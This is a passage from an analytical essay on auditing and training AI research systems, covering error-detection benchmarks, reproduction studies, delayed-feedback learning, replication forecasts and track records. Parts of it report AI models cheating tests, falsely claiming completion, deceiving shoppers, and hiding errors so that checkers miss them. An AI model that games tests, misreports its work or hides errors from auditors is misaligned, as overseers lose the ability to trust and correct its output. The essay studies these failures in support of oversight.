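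The models caught nearly all of the first set of errors, so Litvak made the test harder by deleting information as well as inserting mistakes. In one paper, he removed the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure. On the final set, the best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93.

The seven errors that every system missed were omissions. One of the altered papers, for example, no longer stated whether the researchers had registered their plans in advance or reported every measure they took. Without those statements, readers can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published only the one that worked, so a careful reviewer would ask about this.

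The benchmark did not measure false positives. GPT-5.5 caught 71 planted errors and made 512 comments on the ten papers. Some of the comments that matched no planted error may describe real flaws in the original papers and some may be nonsense, but nobody checked. Another AI model decided whether each comment matched a planted error, and Litvak checked only some of its decisions by hand.

The catch rate replaces q in the rule of three. After 60 random audits that find no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is 5% if the auditors miss nothing, but 3/(60 × 0.71), or about 7%, if they catch 71% of errors. The table also includes a catch rate from Bianchi and colleagues' planted errors and one from a study of natural errors described below.

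| Share of errors the auditor catches | Upper limit after 60 clean audits | Clean audits needed for a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 60 |
| 71% | 7% | 85 |
| 60% | 8% | 100 |
| 21% | 24% | 286 |

Which row applies depends on the catch rate for natural errors, which may well differ from the rate measured on planted ones. Litvak spread his errors evenly over 62 categories, but nobody knows how common each category is in real papers. Suppose an auditor catches 90% of inserted mistakes and 20% of omissions. On a test with equal numbers of each, the catch rate is 55%. If 80% of natural errors are omissions, the catch rate for natural errors is 34%, and the limit after 60 clean audits rises from 9% to 15%.

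Unlike planted errors, natural errors have also gotten past the author's own checks and usually a few reviewers, so they should be harder to catch on average. In a benchmark like Litvak's, the planted errors could be harder to catch instead, because he kept revising them until they were hard for AI models.

A test on natural errors gave much worse results. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* collected 83 published papers containing 91 errors serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction, and no model found more than about 21% of them. According to the paper's project page, the models' confidence did little to show when they were right. The models included o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are several generations old, and the papers came from fields such as mathematics and materials science, so the 71% rate is higher partly because of better models and easier material. Still, an overseer who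 has only a planted-error rate should treat it as optimistic.

Litvak suggests a partial fix. If a checker catches only 10% of the planted errors of some type, then for every natural error of that type it finds, there are probably ten in total. But this method fails for the omissions that no system caught, because there are no detections to multiply.

### Rerunning the experiments

Someone has to run a paper's code to find out whether it produces the reported numbers. The SAI Labs reruns drew on all 168 papers chosen for oral presentation at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the top 0.7% of submissions. The fullest account is 虎嗅网's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese report. Only 104 of the papers had public code. SAI completed 105 reproductions, reproducing more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers and more than 80% in eight. Qazinform also gives counts of 34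 and eight, but out of 92 papers.

In the median paper, the agents reproduced 28 to 30% of the claims. When SAI left out experiments that its agents never started, stopped early or could not fit on their hardware, the median rose to between 42% and 50%. So a good part of the shortfall came from SAI's limited resources. Other failures look like errors in the papers. One paper advertised a method that trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters (its adjustable numbers), but the released version trained 6.31%.

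A smaller study that selected papers at random got a much higher figure. *ReproBridge* (2026) started with 742 ICML spotlight papers, found 241 with code and experiments, and randomly drew 50 of those. Its team dropped 14 because of missing files, heavy computing needs or reliance on closed models. For the remaining 36, the team could numerically match 70.3% of 1,463 results from the main tables. Because the draw was random, this is evidence about the 241 papers, though it is weaker if papers with missing files also tend to have more errors. The result doesn't cover the roughly 500 papers that never entered the draw. The 1,463 results also amount to far fewer independent checks, since one bug can affect every table in a paper.

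The result of a rerun depends heavily on which agent does it. In *RECLAIM* (2026), four AI agents tried to reproduce results from the same 100 papers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded for 27 papers, Qwen3.6-27B for 13 and MiniMax-M2.7 for 10. By contrast, *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* describes twelve runs on four papers that matched all 158 of their targets. Neither the 10% nor the 100% can be treated as the reproducibility rate of machine-learning research.

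Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports on a 19-day public contest in which 1,221 people used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers. An automated judge found at least one false or contested claim in 23% of the papers. But for 242 papers, independent teams reached conflicting results, so at least one team must have been wrong or have tested something different. On the contest page, *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026), ICML 2026 Agent Repro told entrants to choose their own papers and offered $20 in computing credit to each of the first 750. SAI estimates that fully rerunning an oral paper costs a median of about $8,900, so many entrants could only have tried a small version of the experiment. Because entrants chose their own papers and many could test only small versions, the 23% can't be used as an error rate.

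Sometimes the description of a method makes a result hard to check. *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (2026) tested AI agents on 14 astronomy papers. For one paper, the researchers chose in advance 12 reasonable ways to analyse the same data. The answers ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs (a unit of astronomical distance), and only one matched the published value of about 2.70. The astronomy paper had stated the correction that the analysis needed, but the agents did not see why it mattered until they had run all 12 versions. An auditor who had tried one of the other 11 might have reported an error that wasn't there. Trying all 12 and stopping at the match would have taught the auditor little, since one of 12 answers may match by chance.

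Better agents should reduce these false alarms. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) describes Faraday, an agent trained to rebuild experiments from papers. Each task hid one results figure, and Faraday had an hour and a seventh of a high-end chip to recreate it, using GPT-5.5 to write code. In fields it had not trained on, Faraday beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 working alone on 60% of tasks, as scored by an AI judge.

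A failure by Faraday is nonetheless weak evidence against a paper. Many experiments don't fit into an hour, so the agent runs a scaled-down version, and an effect may vanish at the smaller scale even if the original result was right. Its successes are also less reliable than they look, because part of the judge's score depends on how well the agent's results support the paper's claim. That makes sense for well-known papers whose claims are mostly true, but an agent that correctly showed a claim to be false could lose points for it. Other parts of the score reward honesty and a faithful experiment, which should reduce this problem. Overseers should still test such an agent on papers with known errors before using it as an auditor.

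A paper's authors can often settle a mismatch quickly. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) cites several projects in which authors confirmed the problems that agents had found and repaired their code or papers. It also tested having authors complete a checklist about their work beforehand, and found that their answers can change which code the agents inspect and whether the agents ask for corrections. A developer whose system is under audit could steer the auditors in the same way, deliberately or not, so it seems safer to let the auditors finish a first check before the developer explains anything.

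### Paying people to look

People still have to judge the hard cases, and few will do it without pay. The best-known attempt to pay them is ERROR, a programme at the University of Bern modelled on the rewards software companies offer for reported bugs. It started in February 2024 with 250,000 Swiss francs and a plan to examine 100 influential papers over four years. A reviewer receives up to 1,000 francs for checking a paper and up to 2,500 more for finding errors, depending on their severity. The paper's authors receive 250 francs for cooperating and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none.

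Malte Elson, one of the founders, reported in *Nature* in May 2024 that the programme had sent almost 60 invitations, 13 sets of authors had agreed, and reviewers had finished one check, which found minor errors. The programme depends on authors' consent because it can't check a paper thoroughly without their data and help. Authors who suspect a problem in their work are presumably less likely to agree, which would bias the measured error rate downward. Overseers don't need to rely on an AI developer's consent, because they can require it to keep the data, code and logs for every finding and hand them over for any finding the lottery selects.

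At ERROR's basic fee, 60 audits would cost 60,000 francs. Rerunning large experiments costs far more. According to 虎嗅网, SAI estimated that 17 of its 105 papers would cost over $100,000 each to rerun at public cloud prices, and one would cost nearly $2.2 million. If auditors on a budget exclude such papers from the sample, as the *ReproBridge* team did, their error rate won't cover the most expensive work. They could instead sample those papers at a lower known rate and give each one more weight in the estimate.

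AI review costs far less than paying experts. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 cost about $0.30 per paper, or $0.04 for each planted error it caught. Refine.ink, a commercial tool, cost about $50 per paper and $8.77 per error, though it caught some errors that the cheaper models missed. For $600, an overseer could have GPT-5.5 read 2,000 findings. It therefore makes sense to have paid experts check what the models have flagged and some of what they haven't.

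### Whether AI checkers miss what AI authors miss

Copies of one model can't catch errors that the model can't recognise. Critics of AI checking argue that different models may also miss the same errors as each other, because they learn from much the same text. If so, an AI audit could find no errors even when many remain.

Litvak's benchmark measures how much checkers overlap in the errors they miss. Seven of the 100 errors escaped all eleven systems. Fewer than one in 5,000 would have escaped if the systems had missed errors independently, and 29 of the 100 would have escaped if the weaker systems had caught only errors that GPT-5.5 also caught. Some of the overlap arises because certain errors are hard for anyone to find. Litvak also ran the general-purpose models three times each, and the repeat runs found no additional errors. An overseer who can run several checks should use systems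 from different developers.

The benchmark can also be used to model a developer's checks before release. If the developer uses GPT-5.5 and fixes the 71 errors it finds, the other systems would still catch 22 of the remaining 29. If the developer uses all eleven systems and fixes everything they find, the seven omissions remain, and further checks by the same systems will find none of them. Pre-release checking is already common. Qazinform reports that in a survey of 733 researchers who submitted papers to ICML 2026, 35% said that a Google tool had found errors in their manuscripts. As the practice spreads, the errors that reach an auditor will increasingly be the ones that AI checkers miss, so a catch rate of 71% or even 93% will overstate the share of those errors that the checkers can find.

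This evidence concerns overlap among checkers, on papers that people wrote and with errors that Litvak devised with Claude's help. The objection is about overlap between checkers and AI authors, on which there is much less evidence. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, mentions that AI reviews of the agents' drafts raised many of the problems the human experts later found. The agents mostly added caveats instead of fixing the problems. At least in those two projects, then, an AI checker could find many of the flaws in an AI author's work. This weakens the objection to AI checking in general, but the objection still holds for errors that no current model notices, and only people can find out how many of those there are.

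Experts can estimate what share of errors AI checkers catch by auditing a random sample of the findings the checkers passed. Suppose AI checkers read 1,000 findings and flag 200. Experts then examine 50 of the flagged findings and 50 of the other 800, both chosen at random, and find 40 errors in the first group and five in the second. This suggests that about 160 of the flagged findings and 80 of the passed ones are wrong, so the checkers caught about two-thirds of the errors. Unlike a rate based on planted errors, this estimate is based on mistakes the system actually made. It is still imprecise, because five errors in 50 could mean anything from about 26 to 174 wrong findings among the 800, and it leaves out errors that the experts also missed.

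## Training AI systems on late verdicts

Random audits and chance discoveries both give a developer verdicts on some of a system's past findings. The sixth premise is that developers can use these verdicts to train a system to do better work. Training adjusts a model to produce more of the kind of work that was judged good and less of the kind that was judged bad. The developer needs to link each verdict to the right piece of work in time to use it. Most of the verdicts also need to be correct, and they need to cover good work as well as bad.

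### What delay costs a learner

Delay alone does less harm than one might expect. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, studied a learner that repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of options and finds out only later how well each choice turned out. They measured its performance by its regret, which is the reward it loses compared with using the best single option from the start. If the options stay equally good over time, then

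regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + Σ Δᵢ × E[Gᵢ*]

Δᵢ is how much worse option i is, on average, than the best option. Gᵢ* is the largest number of verdicts on option i that are outstanding at any one time, and E[Gᵢ*] is its expected value. Σ is the sum over all the options.

Suppose a research system can use a careful method that gives a correct finding 80% of the time or a hasty one that does so 60% of the time. Each use of the hasty method loses 0.2 correct findings on average. If the system releases 100 findings a month and every verdict takes four years, at most 4,800 verdicts are outstanding at once, so the delay loses at most 960 correct findings. This loss occurs only once, however long the system keeps working. But at 10,000 findings a month, it could reach 96,000.

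Delay adds more regret if conditions can change in any way, including the worst possible one. Joulani and colleagues handle this case by running many copies of the learner, each of which waits for the verdict on its last choice before making another. With 99 verdicts outstanding, there are 100 copies, and each learns from about a hundredth of the experience. A typical learner's regret grows with the square root of the number of choices, so the limit on total regret is ten times as high as it would be without delay. Research is probably somewhere between the two cases, because topics and tools change, but nature doesn't change in whatever way would be worst for the researcher.

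These results assume that every verdict eventually arrives with a record of the choice it belongs to, and that the delay doesn't depend on the verdict. Later discovery doesn't meet these assumptions, because a wrong finding may go unrefuted for years or forever, and a correct finding usually gets no verdict.

Missing verdicts would be tolerable if they were missing at random. *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues, 2021) shows that if each verdict arrives with probability p, regardless of its content, a suitable learner's regret is roughly 1/p times as high as with complete feedback. If one verdict in ten arrives, regret is about ten times as high, but the learner still finds the best option.

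Learning is much harder when the delay depends on the outcome, as in a drug trial where some side effects take longer than others to appear. The verdicts that have arrived are then a biased sample, and the bias can differ between options. Suppose 20% of the careful method's findings are wrong and people discover half of those errors, while 40% of the hasty method's findings are wrong and people discover a twentieth of those errors. People then refute 10% of the careful findings but only 2% of the hasty ones, so a learner that relied on those rates would choose the hasty method.

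Lancewicki and colleagues also give a method for this harder case, but its guarantee depends on how long nearly all the verdicts take to arrive. If the best option beats the next best by 0.2, "nearly all" means 95%. By the earlier estimates, people will never recognise more than about 18 of every 100 wrong findings, so the wait is infinite and the guarantee is empty. The team also proves that no other method can do much better in general. A developer therefore needs another source of information about the missing verdicts.

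### Why "not yet" is not "no"

Advertisers have a simpler version of this problem. They want to know which ads lead to purchases, but a person can take up to a month to buy after seeing an ad. Until then, that person's record looks the same as the record of someone who will never buy. If a developer trains a model too early and counts every missing purchase as a "no", the model will underestimate ads that tend to lead to later purchases.

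Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, handled this by adding a second model that predicts the delay before a purchase. A missing purchase counts as a "no" only after the predicted delay has passed, and the case stays out of the training data until then. Suppose 10% of people who click on an ad eventually buy, with exponentially distributed delays that average ten days. Someone who hasn't bought anything one day after the click still has a 9.1% chance of buying. After 30 days, the chance is just over 0.5%.

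A model goes out of date while its developers wait for better labels. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019), by a team at Twitter, reports that even a five-minute delay in updating a model can badly hurt its performance. The team describes a trade-off between waiting longer for each label and training on more false "no" labels.

Advertisers can settle nearly every case by waiting a month, because a website can record each purchase automatically, but research has no comparable waiting period. Suppose a system releases 1,000 findings, 40% of them wrong, and the discovery chance q is 0.1. People will have refuted 40 of the 400 wrong findings. If the developer labels the other 960 as clean, 360 of those labels (37.5%) are false, which is close to the original 40% error rate. Training on these labels would reward the system for 360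 errors and penalise it for 40.

Even with q at its earlier upper limit of 0.18, 35% of the findings labelled clean would be wrong. The "wrong" label is also unreliable. If critics mistakenly reject 5% of the 600 correct findings, 30 of the 70 findings labelled wrong will be correct.

A developer who knew that q was 0.1 could divide the 40 discovered errors by 0.1 and correctly conclude that about 400 findings were wrong. This would correct the average but not show which 360 of the clean labels were false, and training needs labels for individual findings.

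Silence alone isn't enough to determine q either, as the earlier comparison of a careful system with an ignored one showed. *Stochastic bandits with arm-dependent delays* (Manegueu, Vernade and colleagues, 2020) describes the extreme case, in which an option that always yields a reward, but after an infinite delay, produces exactly the same data as an option that never yields one. The paper's learning method requires a known limit on how slowly rewards can arrive, and the limit it uses implies that every reward eventually arrives.

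Random audits can provide better labels. A perfect audit of 100 of these 1,000 findings would reveal about 40 errors, the same number that waiting revealed, and would also confirm about 60 findings as correct. Real auditors miss some errors, so a few of those 60 labels would be false, but far fewer than 37.5% if the auditors are competent.

### Verdicts on models that developers have replaced

Developers now replace their models much faster than people find errors in research. For example, Anthropic published system cards, which describe how a developer tested a model, for two consecutive versions of Claude (both cited by Bowkis and colleagues). The card for Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 and the one for Opus 4.7 in April.

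Suppose a model releases findings steadily for two months before its successor takes over. With a mean discovery lag of four years, people will by then have found about 2% of the errors they will ever find, or at most about four of every 1,000 wrong findings. After four years they will have found most of these errors, but if a new model came out every two months, the developer would already be training the model's 24th successor.

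The errors that surface in time are also the easiest to find. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that half the discoverable errors have a mean lag of one year and half have a mean lag of seven. About 87% of the errors that people recognise within two months of release will then come from the first group. A developer who trains on early verdicts therefore learns mainly about errors that people would soon have found anyway.

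How useful an old verdict is for training a new model depends on what caused the error. If the cause was bad data or a faulty program, the verdict is useful to any system that still relies on that data or program. For example, the wrong boiling points that Sebastian Pios found could mislead any new model that relied on the same database. If the error came from the old model's own habits, the verdict helps only if the new model has the same habits. There is a little evidence that such habits last, from a single rerun of one research question. When Kirgis and colleagues reran the question with GPT-5.6 Sol, it repeated nearly all the failures of Claude Opus 4.8, a model from a different company.

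A developer can check whether an old verdict is still useful for training by giving the new model the question and data that led the old model to its mistake. The verdict is worth training on only if the new model makes the same mistake. This test requires that the developer kept the original materials and that the new model hasn't already seen the correction. A model that has memorised that one claim about brain scans is false may pass the test but still make the same statistical mistake in a different study.

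### Training away the errors that people find

Even prompt and accurate verdicts can mislead a developer if they cover only some kinds of error. Suppose a system releases 1,000 findings, of which 200 contain a visible error and another 200 contain a hidden one. If people have an 80% chance of discovering each visible error and a 5% chance of discovering each hidden one, they will discover about 160 visible errors and 10 hidden ones.

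The developer then trains the system to produce findings that nobody refutes. The table shows two possible results for the next 1,000 findings.

| Result of training | Visible errors | Hidden errors | Errors discovered | Wrong findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 200 | 200 | 170 | 400 |
| The visible errors disappear | 0 | 200 | 10 | 200 |
| The visible errors become hidden ones | 0 | 400 | 20 | 400 |

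In the first result, discovered errors fall by 94% but wrong findings fall by only half. In the second, discovered errors fall by 88% and the system is exactly as unreliable as before. A developer who counted only discovered errors would see both results as a great success.

A visible error can become a hidden one without any intention to deceive. Suppose an agent tries 20 analyses of the same data and bases a false claim on the only one that supported it. A reader can easily see the problem if the paper lists all 20, but the claim is much harder to refute if the paper leaves out the other 19. In Litvak's test with planted errors, the seven errors that every AI checker missed were all omissions. A system could also avoid refutation by choosing topics that few people study, which would lower exposure rather than the chance of detection.

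Bowkis and colleagues make a similar argument about training on approval, and add that further training could make the remaining errors harder and harder to spot. They also cite evidence that current models sometimes fake success when they can't achieve it. On coding tasks designed to be impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. The rates may be much lower on ordinary research tasks, which are rarely impossible, but these results show that models already behave this way and that training could reward or discourage it.

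Persuasive writing should influence late verdicts less than it influences a reviewer's approval. If a paper wrongly claims that a chemical reaction works, chemists who try the reaction will see it fail, however well the paper is written. Training on late verdicts could therefore remove some of the errors that training on approval leaves behind. It would still favour any error that neither reviewers nor later users notice. Nobody has trained a research system on years of real error discoveries, so the strength of this effect is unknown. If verdicts are as few as the earlier estimates suggest, the training might change very little.

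A developer can tell the two results in the table apart with a random audit whose results are not used in training. If auditors recognise every error, 100 checks will find about 20 errors if the visible ones have disappeared and about 40 if they have become hidden instead. But if auditors recognise only a fifth of hidden errors, they will find about four and eight, a difference that chance could easily produce. If the developer trained the system on the audit results, the system might learn to produce errors that the auditors miss.

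### Practising on finished research

Given these difficulties, a developer may prefer feedback that doesn't require waiting for errors to surface. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research that humans completed after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. The developer can look up the results, which the model can't have learned in training. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest giving an agent the notes, code and drafts from a half-finished project and comparing its continuation with what the human researchers did.

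Grading a model against published results lets developers score it immediately instead of waiting years, but those results may be wrong. About half of the social and behavioural science papers that the SCORE programme tested did not replicate. A developer who treats a published result as the right answer penalises the model whenever it correctly disagrees with a false one.

The cutoff makes this problem worse because only recent results qualify, and people have had little time to find errors in them. With a mean lag of four years, people find only 12% of the errors they will eventually discover within the first six months. Bowkis and colleagues point out that weaker models with earlier cutoffs have more finished projects available. Those projects have also been open to criticism for longer, but what a developer learns from training a weaker model may not apply to a stronger one. Developers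 also have to keep the agent from searching the web for the answer.

A related approach is to train a model to predict the results of studies. Each prediction can be judged right or wrong as soon as the study ends, so the developer doesn't have to decide what it means when no one has reported an error. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training a model to predict the outcomes of existing tests of AI honesty, in the hope that it will get better at designing such tests.

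Skill at predicting results could plausibly transfer to judging designs, because both tasks require understanding why models behave as they do. But someone can predict the score on a flawed test without noticing the flaw. The paper concludes that this kind of training can be no better than the tests it uses. To check whether the skill had transferred, the developer would have to judge the designs directly, the difficult task that the predictions were supposed to replace.

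### Simulating the consequences

A developer can simulate the consequences of a model's work instead of waiting for them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *RLHS* with chatbots that advise people on what to buy, where to eat and which online course to take. Developers usually train chatbots by having someone judge each conversation when it ends. At that point a shopper hasn't used the product, so the judgement depends on what the shopper expects, and the chatbot can raise those expectations by exaggerating. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a second AI model simulates what happens after the purchase, and the evaluator judges the conversation only after seeing that outcome.

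In the shopping task, the chatbot could see the price and eight features of each of three products, but the shopper had to ask about the features. Another language model played the shopper during training. Liang and colleagues scored each decision by its true value to the shopper. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. A suitable product scored up to 1, with a higher score the closer its price was to that of the cheapest suitable one. During training on immediate judgements, satisfaction rose while the true value fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot trained this way falsely claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the shopper wanted, while the chatbot trained with hindsight correctly replied that none did.

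The team then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people, who rated the service once before and once after learning whether the product met their needs.

| Measure | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
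| Rate of regretted purchases | 64% | 23% |

People's first ratings of the chatbots were almost identical, so immediate feedback would not have shown which one gave better advice. This is good evidence that judgements made after the outcome can train a more honest system than judgements made before it. Some of the benefit carried over to other tasks. The average score on a set of hallucination tests rose from 0.44 to 0.50 after training on hindsight judgements about shopping alone, but fell slightly, to 0.43, after training on immediate judgements.

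The method is harder to apply to research, because the simulator needs information about how things turn out. In the shopping task, the product's real features were already recorded. To simulate a laboratory test of the proposed link between the gene DCTN1 and cholesterol, OpenAI would need to know whether the link exists.

Liang and colleagues argue that the method can reduce deception even if the simulator is inaccurate. If the simulator's mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot tells the shopper, the chatbot gains nothing by distorting the shopper's expectations. That removes one reason to mislead people, but it wouldn't make a research system's findings correct. If a simulated laboratory contained the same error as the published literature, it would reward findings that repeated the error. A simulator and a research system built from the same model would probably have many such errors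 in common. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that simple simulations may be insufficient for outcomes that unfold over many stages, as most effects of research do.

### Forecasting which findings will replicate

Replication forecasts are the substitute with the most direct evidence from research. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026), part of SCORE, collected human forecasts for 3,000 papers in two ways. In Replication Markets, people traded assets whose value depended on whether a claim replicated, and the market price served as the estimated probability. In repliCATS, groups discussed each claim, and a formula combined their members' estimates.

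The team could check these forecasts against only 37 replications. The markets classified 73% of the papers correctly and repliCATS 68%, using the median of several scoring methods. The Center for Open Science quotes success rates of 76% and 78%, but those are from the best-performing scoring methods. Given one paper that replicated and one that didn't, either approach would give the first a higher forecast about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. All these figures are rough because the sample is small. An observed accuracy of 73% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 57% to 85%.

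Forecasts this accurate would still give better labels than assuming that unrefuted findings are correct. In the earlier example, the system produced 1,000 findings, 400 of them wrong. If forecasters were right about 73% of both the correct and the wrong findings, they would approve 438 correct findings and 108 wrong ones. About 20% of the approved findings would then be wrong, compared with 37.5% of the unrefuted ones. The developer would also have these labels within weeks.

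Replication forecasts become a problem when the developer trains on them because, like a shopper's first rating, they are judgements people make before seeing the outcome. A system could learn to imitate the features forecasters trust without doing better research. The forecasters' 73% accuracy comes from papers whose authors weren't trying to please them, so it might not hold for a system trained to do so. A replication forecast also doesn't reveal whether a paper has the wrong explanation for a correct result.

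It therefore seems safer to use forecasts to choose which findings to test. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) found that forecasts were somewhat informative but far from perfect, and much less informative than running the replications.

Machine forecasts would be cheap enough to produce for every finding, but SCORE's were not accurate enough. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer et al., 2026) describes three systems built to predict how human experts would rate a claim. One was a market in which software bots traded, and the others used methods such as analysing the structure of a paper's argument. Their scores matched the overall spread of human judgements modestly well but did not distinguish claims that replicated from those that didn't. A developer who compared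 the scores only with the experts' ratings could have missed this failure.

Newer AI models may do better, but they have few real outcomes to learn from. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 1 Results* describes a later contest in which ten teams received the outcomes of past replication projects as training data, then were asked to forecast the replicability of 132 new claims. The training data contained hundreds of outcomes, far fewer than the 10,000 examples Liang and colleagues used for each kind of advice they taught their chatbots to give.

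## Building a track record for an AI research system

The seventh premise is that a system's past record predicts the quality of its future work. People rely on records when they can't judge the work themselves. A patient who knows nothing about surgery can still ask how many times the surgeon has done an operation and how often it went wrong. Building a record also requires less information than training does, because an error rate is useful even if nobody knows which of the unchecked findings are wrong.

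### What a record has to contain

The main difficulty in calculating an error rate is deciding what to count in the denominator. Suppose a developer runs a system on 200 problems and publishes the ten answers that look best, and nine of them prove correct. The record shows 90% correct, but it reflects the developer's choice of answers as much as the system's work. A usable record counts every finding the system released, and also every attempt if it is meant to measure how often the system succeeds.

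The overseer has to fix a rule for what counts as failure before the results come in. The measured error rate can depend heavily on that rule. In an audit of four AI research systems, Wang and colleagues examined nine claims about a traffic-forecasting project by one of them, AI-Scientist-v2, and asked whether the code that ran matched the method described. One claim didn't match, and the other eight had too little information to decide. The error rate is 11% if undecided claims count as correct and 100% if they count as failures. Wang and colleagues count them as failures but also print the separate counts, so readers can apply their own rule.

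An overseer also needs to know what share of the findings anyone has checked, and how long the rest have been open to criticism. Finally, the past work has to resemble the future work the overseer wants to judge.

### How accurate Kosmos was

Kosmos is an AI system that takes a dataset and a research goal, works for up to 12 hours, and writes reports. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), who built the system, asked scientists to check 102 statements from three of these reports. The team sorted the statements by whether they came from data analysis, the literature, or an interpretation that combined the two. The scientists then ran their own analysis or literature search, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited, and marked each statement as supported or refuted.

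| Kind of statement | Checked | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 28 | 23 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 19 | 11 | 57.9% |
| All | 102 | 81 | 79.4% |

The percentages come from the paper, and the counts are the whole numbers that produce them. With only 19 interpretations, the true accuracy for that group could be anywhere from about a third to four-fifths. A gap in this direction is still plausible, because Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones, and the experts noticed that it makes claims that are too strong. Each of its "discovery narratives" contains about 25 claims, so about five are likely to be wrong.

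The denominator is 102 statements from three reports chosen by the company that makes Kosmos. The company calls the reports "representative", which doesn't mean they were chosen at random. The paper also shows how people can shape what a system appears to produce. For one of the seven discoveries it presents, the team ran Kosmos for 35 cycles but preferred the more coherent findings it had reached after eight. The team wrote new titles and summaries for those findings by hand before generating the final report.

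The rule for failure was fairly clear, but it did not allow for uncertain final verdicts. Experts could at first answer "unsure", but if the wording was the problem, the team clarified the statement and asked for a definite verdict. A statement about the literature passed if a source supported it, even if the source was wrong.

Experts gave these verdicts soon after the reports were written. Nobody seems to have checked how many of the 81 supported statements have since been refuted or questioned. Such a follow-up would show what kinds of error experts miss at first.

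### Erdős problems and the missing denominator

AI work in mathematics has a longer public record. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems in papers and letters. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, began collecting them on a website in 2023 and marking each one as open or solved. The mathematician Terence Tao started a separate public page that lists what AI systems have contributed.

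Some early claims lasted only hours or days. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's researchers quickly retreated after criticism. According to Scientific American, two mathematicians had used ChatGPT to find solutions already in the literature. On Christmas morning, two young enthusiasts announced that a language model had solved problem 333 by itself. A few hours later, someone else pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a paper published in 1977.

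When an AI system solved problem 728 in January 2026, nobody could find an earlier solution. But Tao noted that in most previous cases, one had later turned up. Google DeepMind's count of new solutions fell in the same way. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran Google's model on 700 problems that Bloom's site marked as open, and reported answers to 13. A week after first posting the paper, they reclassified one apparently new solution as a rediscovery, which left five new answers and eight already in the literature. By August, Quanta Magazine reported that four were new and nine were already in the literature.

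In these cases, critics refuted the claim to be first, but the mathematics could still be correct. A record therefore has to state whether a correct but old result counts as a failure. These errors came to light quickly because the website's users knew the literature and cared about the problems. Later discovery works less well for errors in the proofs themselves. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, writes that sites such as Bloom's already contain dozens of AI-generated proofs, and that for a substantial number of them no expert has volunteered to check and vouch for the argument.

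The public list is a good record of which problems have been solved, but it can't show how often AI systems succeed. Anyone can try a problem with any model and say nothing if it fails. Tao complains that developers announce successes but not failures, and often don't disclose how many attempts they made or how much people helped. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem* repeats his warning that the problems also vary in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude". Someone can therefore build an impressive list by picking easy ones.

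In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, set out to supply the missing count of attempts, including failures. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a test of 68 conjectures that Bloom chose from the 652 Erdős problems still open, looking for the hardest and most interesting. Five models each had one attempt at every conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove it in Lean. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

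Astra also disproved a third conjecture, but the attempt exceeded the budget. Epoch AI had measured spending at an older model's prices, and at Astra's actual prices the attempt cost $405. The budget rule was already in place, so the result did not count and the score stayed at 2 of 68. In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra solved five conjectures in all, using more than $220,000 of computing, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. It solved two of the five in only one of three attempts each, so a single attempt can easily understate what a model can do.

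Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the test's web page, reported that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts. That 25% isn't comparable with Astra's 3% because it includes solutions by anyone, with any budget and any number of attempts.

The table compares this test with three others. In First Proof, mathematicians give AI systems problems that they have solved but never published, and experts referee the answers. *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* (Howlett, 2026) concluded after the first round, in February, that AI was not about to replace mathematicians. The table shows the second round.

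| Test | How the problems were chosen | Problems | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, January 2026 | Marked as open on Bloom's site | 700 | 5 apparently new | 0.7% |
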